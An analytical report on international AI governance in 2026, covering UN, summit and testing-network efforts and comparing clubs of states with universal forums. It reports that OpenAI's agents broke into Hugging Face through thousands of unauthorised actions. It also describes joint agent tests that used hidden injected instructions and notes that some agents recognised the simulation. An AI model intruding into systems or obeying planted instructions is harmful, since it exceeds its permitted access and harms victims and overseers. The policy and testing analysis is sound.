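The Security Council deals with threats to international peace, so France first had to explain why AI belonged there. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses, in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. If AI helps a terrorist group make a weapon, the Council clearly has a role. Its role is less obvious if people lose control of AI, because there may be no hostile state or group to act against, although the consequences could be as serious.

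Ministers heard from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and from the heads of three AI companies. Bengio said agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 of those actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, saying they could slow down if they chose. He called for governments to license frontier AI.

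All four speakers also made proposals for international cooperation, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out:

| Speaker | What the speaker asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities |
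| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, systems to verify states' commitments, common tests, and notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents, including mandatory sharing of the full record of what an agent did |

Altman, Amodei and Delangue agreed most on incident reporting. Delangue's version would require companies to hand over the complete record, which would make it the most useful to other countries because companies couldn't leave out the embarrassing parts. It would also reveal the most about how a company's models work, and neither Altman nor Amodei asked for it. Amodei's idea of verification goes further than anything in the September Call, which only asks UN members to explore an institution that could "enable" verification.

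Unlike the others, Delangue was more worried about a few companies and countries having powerful AI while everyone else goes without, and he wanted wider use of open-source tools. Many developing countries share his concern. But open models are hard to recall once people have downloaded them, so his remedy could make it harder to stop the misuse that Bengio and Amodei fear.

Governments gave familiar answers. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France's minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must ensure AI is safe and companies are transparent, and that people will get the full benefits only once regulation is in place. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for equal attention to development and security, while Michael Kratsios repeated the American objection to global governance.

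The Center on International Cooperation's account of the meeting mentions no resolution or other agreed text. That was unsurprising, because a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Altman and Amodei did go on record before governments as favouring common standards, so a diplomat who later proposes a reporting system can quote them.

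### What China and Russia want

China supports a central role for the UN more firmly than any other permanent member except perhaps France. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). He also promoted Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. In the summer of 2026 Fu said China would work with other countries through the UN on the major questions, China Daily (2026) reports.

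Fu gave the fullest version of this case at the Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and asked for developing countries to have more say. He wanted compatible national rules and technical standards first, then a global framework with broad support. He also called for better emergency responses to AI's risks and for humans always to make the final decision when militaries use AI.

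Fu also attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides. He was talking about supply chains and each country's right to choose its AI suppliers, so his target was more likely American programmes such as Pax Silica than Western leaders' calls for international AI controls.

China has practical reasons for this position. It does not belong to the G7, and at the UN it can count on support from governments that want affordable technology. Guterres recalled in a speech published by UN India that China helped bring about the General Assembly's first resolution on building AI capacity, which passed by consensus. China also belongs to a Group of Friends on the subject, which Fu addressed in May (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). Supporting the UN requires little of China at present, since neither the Panel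 nor the Dialogue gives foreigners the right to inspect Chinese laboratories.

China is meanwhile building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu told the Council that it was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more states to join the 29 that had signed up by August. It could complement the UN's work if it mostly trains officials and shares open models. But if it starts to write standards, governments will have to choose which body to follow, and China will have weakened the UN, which it calls the main channel. Although the organisation is open to new members, it resembles a club more than a universal forum because it includes only the states that chose to join.

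Russia agrees that people must control AI but wants each state to decide how. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that international dialogue must be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. In December 2024, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, Russia had objected to treating AI as a separate subject in the Council and accused Western countries of trying to dominate its governance. By 2026 it was at least discussing how to govern AI. But its conditions would be restrictive, because consensus would let any government block a decision, and talks only between governments could leave out the companies and scientists who know most about the models.

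### Bridgetown and the proposed framework

Guterres had spent the autumn trying to turn this attention into something more definite. On 16 September he told competitors in AI that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework.

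Guterres wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica. Countries would get help to put these into practice. He said countries should develop the framework within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The technical parts are close to those in the September Call and Britain's Manchester Compact. The main addition is the promise of help for every country, which matters because a testing standard is of little use to a government with nobody who can run the test.

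Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for such capacity. The UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

It is less clear what oversight would mean. Before the summit, Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Such a voluntary guide could be ready in a year, but it would give nobody the authority to oversee OpenAI. Guterres will therefore get independent oversight only if some governments write it into their own laws.

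Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he can't hold anyone to the deadline himself. His successor would have to take up the proposal and persuade governments to work on it. The deadline falls four days before G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester. This timing gives Britain and the UN a reason to coordinate, but it also gives governments that dislike one process an excuse to wait for the other.

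More than 250 people attended the summit, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, and had not planned to negotiate a text. The summit did issue a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants suggested sharing AI processors through regional pools, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

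Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the case for small states. According to 谭's report, she said that a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, and that safety and inclusion therefore belong together. An interviewer asked whether she would make a frontier laboratory pay for the damage when its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether she wanted a "kill switch" that could block a company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and argued that the ability to say "No more" should be a condition of the sale.

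A kill switch would help a government that found a foreign model misbehaving in its hospitals or tax office. It would not help against an agent attacking from abroad, because the victim is not a customer. Australia's health database was in that position. Liability would help more in such cases, but Barbados would still have to collect from a company with few or no assets on the island.

Barbados also has only about 280,000 people, so a company could refuse its conditions and lose very little. Refusing the same clause from a hundred governments would be much harder. This is the best practical argument for a UN framework, since small states that agree on common terms can bargain together even if the framework is voluntary. Emmanuel Macron similarly said in his video message to the summit that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets.

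Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Participants did urge support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. The leaders' campaign and the UN's are therefore more closely connected than their origins suggest. Norway and Finland need a universal forum to take up their idea for an institution, and Guterres needs governments willing to push for it.

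### The objections and the UN's replies

One objection to the UN is that it is slow. Almost 22 months passed between the Compact and the first Global Dialogue, and the companies replaced their best models several times in that period. According to the transcript of the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a speaker at the closing session in Geneva worried that rules could be out of date by the time anyone finished them. Gill answered that the UN should help countries learn from one another as the technology changes, rather than repeat the model of the 1950s. The Panel also worked quickly once it existed, as its brief on agents showed. This is a fair defence of the UN as a source of evidence, but it is less convincing for binding rules, which the UN has not yet started to negotiate.

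The UN General Assembly can decide by vote, so a single member can't block a decision, although critics often assume it can. The 117 governments that appointed the Scientific Panel did so over American opposition. However, most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. A majority can create a panel or endorse a framework without the United States, but it can't make an American company open its laboratory.

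**Access to models.** The UN has no testing institute, and none of its AI bodies can inspect an unreleased model. Guterres would reply that countries need their own capacity to test AI under local conditions. Any competent team can do much of this testing on a released product, especially for safety in a neglected language. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running on models that OpenAI did not intend to release. To test for risks of that kind, outsiders need either the developer's consent or the backing of its home government.

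The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose obligations on every state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Guterres admitted in Bridgetown that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to a few companies. He still thinks the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. He is right that no rival can match that legitimacy, but it has not so far persuaded a veto power to change its position.

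But governments can change their positions. In December 2024 the Biden administration told the Security Council that it favoured a global consensus approach to AI. There is also a precedent for creating a strong international body without the Council imposing it. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the General Assembly in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was established in July 1957, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. The UN gave them a place to make the proposal and negotiate its terms, but the agency depended on both governments wanting it.

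## The case for AI summits and technical networks

Supporters of summits and shared testing point out that there is no accepted measure of how dangerous an AI model is. They argue that rules written now would lock in poor tests, and that negotiating binding rules would drive away the United States, China or AI companies, whose cooperation testers need. They therefore want governments to keep meeting, collect voluntary promises and test models together until they know enough to write rules that work.

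The four summits held so far partly support this argument. The United States and China both signed the main text at two of them.

| Summit | Main subject | Who backed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Risk thresholds and company promises | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | Signed both | Signed neither |
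| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusion and sustainability | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development | 86 countries and two organisations, later 89 and two | Signed | Signed |

### Bletchley and Seoul

China and the United States both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and systems that people might fail to control. They agreed to build a shared understanding of the evidence, develop safety policies at home and support a network of researchers. Each country remained free to choose its own approach, which helps explain why so many could sign. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

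A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. So from the beginning, the summits had a large group for discussing the dangers and a smaller one for testing, and China was only ever part of the large group.

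*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) includes a statement in which ministers recognised that an AI model could pose a severe risk by helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meetings, but China did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

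Sixteen companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks and which risks they would consider intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they would "not develop or deploy" it, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. Signing does not show that the companies kept these promises. But the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed even though its government had not accepted the ministers' text, which is good evidence for the supporters' claim that voluntary promises can reach companies when agreements between governments fail.

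### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the agenda to access, jobs, the environment and investment. China and India signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States did not, in line with its objections to international rules, and neither did Britain, whose government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The statement contained no shared risk thresholds, so the ministers' plan from Seoul had lapsed within nine months. (The Paris Call of 2026 is a different document, although Macron hosted both meetings.)

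India held the next summit from 16 to 20 February 2026 and put development first. Representatives of more than 100 countries came, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration appeared late on the Saturday, a day after most people had expected it, and that both the United States and China endorsed it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) explains that the declaration has seven themes, which the hosts called chakras, and that its principles are voluntary. Trust in AI is one of several concerns, alongside wider access and efficiency. Governments did not return to the thresholds they had promised in Seoul to define.

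India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, first announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *New Delhi Declaration* gives the same total, as 89 countries and two organisations, but dates it to the Saturday of Vaishnaw's announcement, probably by mistake.

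The American and Chinese signatures matter most, but they are weaker evidence of the summit's success than they seem. The United States endorsed the declaration in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance, so it evidently saw no constraint in the text. China signed too, but one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. If summits are valuable because they get Chinese and American experts to talk to each other, the New Delhi summit achieved less than its list of signatories suggests.

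### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, announced the dates at the UN's Global Dialogue in July and said Switzerland wanted to stress participation by all countries, including developing ones (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). He also wanted closer links between the people who write norms, scientists and those who put AI to use. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, called India a key partner for the summit after talks with Narendra Modi, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

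The Swiss government set out its plans for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva on 12 August. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are using AI for innovation and social progress, and developing and using it responsibly. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the expected cost at nearly six million francs and reports that sponsors are to have no influence. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will carry out the plans for the summit, which is meant to bring science and diplomacy together.

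OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach three weeks before the announcement, but neither priority singles out frontier models or loss of control, though the second is broad enough to include them. The Geneva meeting is also five months before G20 leaders meet in Manchester, so Britain could use it to test parts of its compact with a larger group of countries.

### How the measurement network tests models

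The leaders who signed the Seoul declaration also said they wanted a network to advance the science of AI safety, and government testing bodies launched one in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not members themselves. Kenya, the only African member, did not sign.

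The network has published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. In the second test, from February 2025, members examined whether a model's safeguards still work when people use other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from public sets of test questions about violent crime, privacy and other harms. Singapore's institute put the questions to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and people at each institute then graded them again in the languages they knew.

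Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with a gap of no more than about 10 to 15 per cent, even in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, for which developers have plenty of training data. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions, which a grader looking only for warnings would miss. Most results came from a single run with few human graders, so they are more useful for deciding what to investigate further than for judging how safe either model was.

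In July 2025 the members moved on to testing agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain led the work on cyberattacks and Singapore the work on fraud and leaks of private information. In Singapore's part, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that they could not cause real harm. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, while in others the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the criminal request, or carried out the innocent one without obeying the hidden instruction.

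The larger agent passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. These figures partly reflect incompetence, because an agent could also fail by mishandling its tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks failed. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently with a real bank account.

The AI graders' results matter more for anyone writing rules. The AI graders disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the AI graders classed the request as harmless. A law requiring agents to pass an automatically graded test in 2025 would have cleared some that people judged unsafe.

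This is the best evidence for letting the science mature before writing detailed testing standards, but it does not support delaying other rules. A company can report a serious incident or isolate its test computers properly without an agreed way of grading an agent's behaviour.

### Who does the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of all three testing exercises to identify what each institute did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running a model in any of the exercises.

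Kenya's contribution still grew. In the second test, its staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, so risks that worry Kenyans became part of an international test. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which those tools were least reliable. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give a country the power to evaluate.

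Canada's similar role suggests that money is not the whole explanation. The records cannot show whether either country wanted to run models but was unable to, or preferred to divide the work. Either way, a government whose only experience is grading models' answers would struggle to check a company's claims on its own. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

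### The change of name and the first guide

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the network. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Britain became the network's coordinator.

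The American member had already dropped the word "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the centre, which is part of NIST, with founding the network. It says the United States takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims are hard to reconcile with ever admitting China. They also suggest that the new name made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The United States did not take part in the third joint test, but it hosted the San Diego meeting five months later.

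The network has recently produced guidance on testing AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of agreement that members listed in February 2026. They agreed that testers should say beforehand what they are trying to learn, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. Members had not settled how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, or how much to publish about dangerous abilities.

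They completed their first guide to good practice when they met in Seoul in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside testers, covers tests that a computer can grade. It tells them to compare the automatic grades with human judgements on a sample of answers, which the joint tests had shown to be necessary. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, which are the subjects closest to the Hugging Face breach. Members plan to give particular attention to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

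### Why the Paris Call leans on the network

The Paris Call puts nobody in charge of its common testing framework, and the network could help run it. The signatories hope the framework can make evaluations accessible "to countries across different regions", according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. The network already has members on five continents, a coordinator and experience of running the same test in several countries. Canada, France, Japan and Britain belong to the network and signed the Call.

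The network also includes the United States, which did not sign the Call. The American centre's agreements with developers give its experts information about frontier models that most signatories cannot get themselves. Through the network, the other governments can work with those experts on methods without asking the US government to endorse the Call.

The network's members have also begun to address what is too sensitive to publish, a question the signatories left open. In an essay that the UK institute summarises, Canada's testing body proposes that evaluators disclose their purpose and methods but withhold data on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as details of how to get round a model's safeguards. A shared repository could adopt this as its working rule.

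But the signatories gave the network no money and no new mandate. Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed the Call but have no seat in the network, although Norway's agreement with Britain gives it a way to share in the work. The common framework is also supposed to cover loss of control, but the network has not yet published guidance on that subject.

### Did the summits trade safety for numbers?

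The main criticism of the summits is that hosts attracted more countries by dropping safety. At Bletchley, 28 countries warned of catastrophe, while at New Delhi 86 agreed to voluntary principles about sharing the benefits of AI. Between the two summits, governments abandoned their plan to define severe risk, and the testing network removed "safety" from its name.

The criticism fits New Delhi best. It fits Paris only partly, because the French text said less about severe risks and the United States and Britain still did not sign it, Britain partly because it said too little about security. Strong language does not always keep countries away either. China and the United States both accepted it at Bletchley, where they were asked to study the danger, which required little of them. China dropped out in Seoul, when governments began to discuss where to set limits. Governments at the summits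 have therefore found it easier to agree that AI is dangerous than to decide what anyone must do about it.

Many of the countries that joined later also had their own reasons to put access to AI first. A government with few computers and no testing staff may reasonably worry more about being left out of AI than about a laboratory in California losing control of it. People who call this a retreat from safety assume that every country shared the first summit's priorities.

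Defenders of the summits reply that their main products were testing institutes and a review of the evidence, rather than declarations. Britain announced its testing institute at Bletchley, and other governments followed. The first summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts under Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The testing bodies and the report both continued after the summits changed focus in Paris, and the network of testing bodies has kept an American administration hostile to global governance working with nine other members.

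This reply is persuasive about the United States but not about China. Chinese officials attend the summits, where little testing gets done, but China has no seat in the network that does the testing. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a smaller project, in which Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents could do routine office work without leaking data. A project of that size with a Chinese institute would be easier to arrange than Chinese membership in the network.

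The network is also slow. Its members tested agents in July 2025 but published the full report in January 2026, after developers had released newer models. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint test by the network. The case for waiting until the science is ready depends on the science catching up. But in the sixteen months after the July test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the network had still not published its guide to testing agents.

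## Do small groups of states achieve more than universal forums?

In 2026, small groups of states produced texts faster than universal forums, and the two calls deal more directly with the most dangerous models. But no forum of any size has produced a new rule that a company or government must obey. The table compares six efforts as they stood in early December. The last column shows how far each dealt with testing, incident reporting, capability thresholds and verification.

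| Effort | States | US and China | Companies | Time from proposal to text | Legal force | Testing, incident reporting, thresholds, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September Call | 20 and the European Commission at launch; 32 and the Commission by 20 November | Both out | None signed | Under two weeks | None | All four |
| Paris Call | 9 by 10 November | Both out | Nine or ten signed | Not public; seven weeks after the September Call | None | Testing and incident reporting; verification named once; no thresholds |
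| G7 at Evian, June | 7 | US in, China out | Executives joined a lunch | Not public | None | Leaders discussed incident sharing; no reported commitments on the four |
| New Delhi declaration, February | 89 by 24 February, and two organisations | Both in | None signed | Not public; a year after the previous summit | None | General principles on trust; no thresholds |
| Global Dialogue, July | 193 could attend; about 170 did | Both in | Took part in discussions | Almost 22 months from the Global Digital Compact to the first meeting | None | Delegates discussed testing, incident reports and verification; no negotiated text |
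| Security Council meeting, 23 September | 15 members | Both in, each with a veto | Three company chiefs spoke | No agreed text reported | The Council can bind states, but no decision reported | Speakers asked for testing, incident reporting and verification |

The launch figure for the September Call comes from the President of Finland, and the Paris figure from the Dutch government. Nobody has published the date when work on the Paris Call began, but its signatories mention the Security Council meeting, so officials must have finished the text after 23 September. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN members met in Geneva. The lower figure in the table comes from a speaker who was there.

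### How much the speed is worth

The leaders produced the September Call in two weeks, compared with 22 months for the Global Dialogue, partly because they left the hard negotiations for later. The Call needed only a short text and some signatures, whereas to create the Dialogue, governments had to agree on a mandate, choose co-chairs and find a secretariat. If UN members ever negotiate the institution that the leaders want them to explore, they will face the same slow work with more at stake.

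The UN can also be quick when it only has to hold a meeting. France brought ministers and company chiefs to the Security Council two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The delay comes when many governments have to agree on something.

### Do more signatures mean weaker words?

Agreements with more signatories are likely to be weaker. If everyone has to agree, the least willing government limits how strong the text can be, which the political scientist Arild Underdal called the law of the least ambitious programme. A new member can lower that limit but can't raise it. The New Delhi declaration fits this pattern, since 89 countries agreed on voluntary principles and left out thresholds.

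The other rows fit less well with the idea that smaller groups achieve more. The G7 has only seven members, yet its leaders agreed on less about frontier models at Evian than 20 governments did in September. The Paris Call had fewer than half as many states as the September Call had at launch, but its wording on outside evaluators is weaker.

Weak wording does not always attract more signatures either. The declaration at the February 2025 summit was a general call for open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain and the United States both rejected it. Britain wanted more substance, while US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports.

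The wording of an agreement seems to depend more on whether the people who would have to change their behaviour help to write it. Anything the G7 agreed at Evian needed the US government's approval, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to accept the Paris Call before they could sign it. Neither the US government nor the two companies had to approve the September Call. Six cases are too few to prove this, and what the United States will sign also depends partly on who is in office. In 2024, under President Biden, it joined the ministers in Seoul who planned to define severe risks.

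The September Call looks like an exception to the trade-off between strong wording and wide support, because it has the strongest wording in the table and its list of countries grew by more than half in two months. This is partly because Støre and Stubb finished the text before most governments saw it, so leaders who joined in October could not soften it. Underdal's law applies to governments that negotiate together. Opening a finished text for signature avoids that negotiation, and a small group can do this more easily than the UN.

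The more important reason is that signing requires very little of the leaders. They address their firmest request, for mandatory testing, to companies, none of which signed. They ask much less of their own governments.

The September Call mostly avoids the trade-off between wide membership and strong commitments because it binds no one. It would show that a large group can achieve both if its signatories made testing mandatory in national law and most of the 32 countries still backed it. The EU's AI Act can't count as an effect of the Call, because the EU adopted it in 2024, before the Call.

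### Who writes rules for the absent?

Critics of clubs object that a few governments write rules that everyone else must accept. This has happened with money laundering rules. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and its roughly 40 members now write standards that more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. The Task Force publishes a list of places that fall short, and foreign banks become more cautious about doing business there. Most of the places on the list have no seat of their own at the Task Force.

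Nobody suffers in that way for ignoring the September Call or the Paris Call. But Macron wants acceptance of the Paris Call's principles to become a condition of access to markets. If large markets imposed that condition, developers might change their products for everyone or withdraw them from small markets that were not worth the extra cost. Either response would affect countries that never discussed the principles.

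Absent countries also have no say in what the rules cover. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, say AI is "not a race between a handful of countries or companies" and want a more inclusive global dialogue. They are most concerned about the early use of commercial AI in weapons, surveillance and other threats to rights, and data centres' use of electricity and water. The Paris signatories dealt with biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, which the Elders also fear. Neither group of leaders proposed anything on surveillance or data centres.

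The UN's consultations show how much the choice of participants matters. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two calls therefore start from a priority that most governments may not share. That supports the critics, although a government's ranking doesn't always reflect what its people want.

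The leaders can reasonably reply that both calls are open to new signatures and already have African and Gulf signatories. The September signatories also left the question of a new institution to the UN, where every state has a say.

A government that joined the September Call in November could accept or decline the text but not change it. Neither the September launch list nor the Dutch list for Paris includes a country from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. The 20 launch countries have just under half a billion people, about 6% of the world's population. Some of the 12 countries that joined later may have narrowed these gaps.

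The point about the UN is a good defence of the September Call, because the countries missing from the list would help design any institution. It is a weak defence of the Paris Call, which gives the UN no task and looks to the ten-member measurement network for help with testing.

UN agencies use small groups too. In July the head of the International Telecommunication Union joined Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce to launch the AI for Good Global Commission. It has about 44 members, according to Tanner and colleagues, including leaders from countries such as Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Four of its countries, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan and Singapore, also signed the September Call. The commission's priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is closer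 to what governments asked for in the UN's consultations. But it is still a small group, and most countries had no part in choosing its members.

A seat in a universal forum is also only as valuable as the forum's decisions. At a closed Brookings event on 23 July, several experts saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others thought its discussions had stayed abstract.

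The objection about absent countries is therefore weak against the September Call, which is a request that anyone can ignore. It will become stronger against the Paris Call if the signatories' testing framework becomes a condition of trade. The signatories could address this now by publishing a draft of the framework and inviting comments from countries that have not signed. This would take them a few months, and the Financial Stability Board already publishes its draft standards for comment.

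### Feeding the UN, replacing it or competing with it

The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the coalitions of like-minded states and the US–China deal on incidents "might eventually meet" in the UN's new processes. For that to happen, these small groups would have to try out tests and reporting forms among themselves, then take the ones that worked to the General Assembly, where other countries could amend and adopt them.

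Protection of the ozone layer developed in a similar way. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-destroying chemicals. A fund for poorer countries and restrictions on trade with non-members encouraged others to join, and every UN member eventually did. The precedent is encouraging but not a close one, because the UN Environment Programme ran the negotiations from the start and the United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, was among the first to sign.

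If the September Call is contributing to the UN's work, its proposals should appear in a UN text sponsored partly by countries that never signed the Call. A revised version of the proposals would be a better sign than an exact copy, since it would show that those countries had been able to change something. The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is a good opportunity for this because it coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

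Clubs could also replace the UN on frontier AI. Members would create their own secretariat, write standards and require compliance with them for access to their markets. UN meetings might continue, but ministers would send junior officials. An early clue will be who runs the public repository promised in Paris. If the signatories give it to the measurement network or to Canada's proposed board and offer other UN members no part in running it, they will have started to build a separate system. The agreement between Britain and Norway, published by the Cabinet Office, shows that two signatories were ready to start work without the UN, though the agreement is too small to replace it.

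Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, although the Scientific Panel has a three-year term. Norway, Finland and the other September signatories could campaign to renew the Dialogue. If they let it end after that session in New York, their request for a UN institution will look much less serious.

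The forums could also compete, with each group of countries promoting its own rules, as American and Chinese programmes already do. Several participants in July worried that Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization would encourage governments to think in terms of two camps. Speakers also noted that the Chinese organisation had no Western participants and few African ones, and described it as mostly for show. There is less evidence of rivalry between the leaders' calls and the UN. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to Pax Silica, signed the September Call and has a place on the AI for Good commission, so governments do not yet have to choose.

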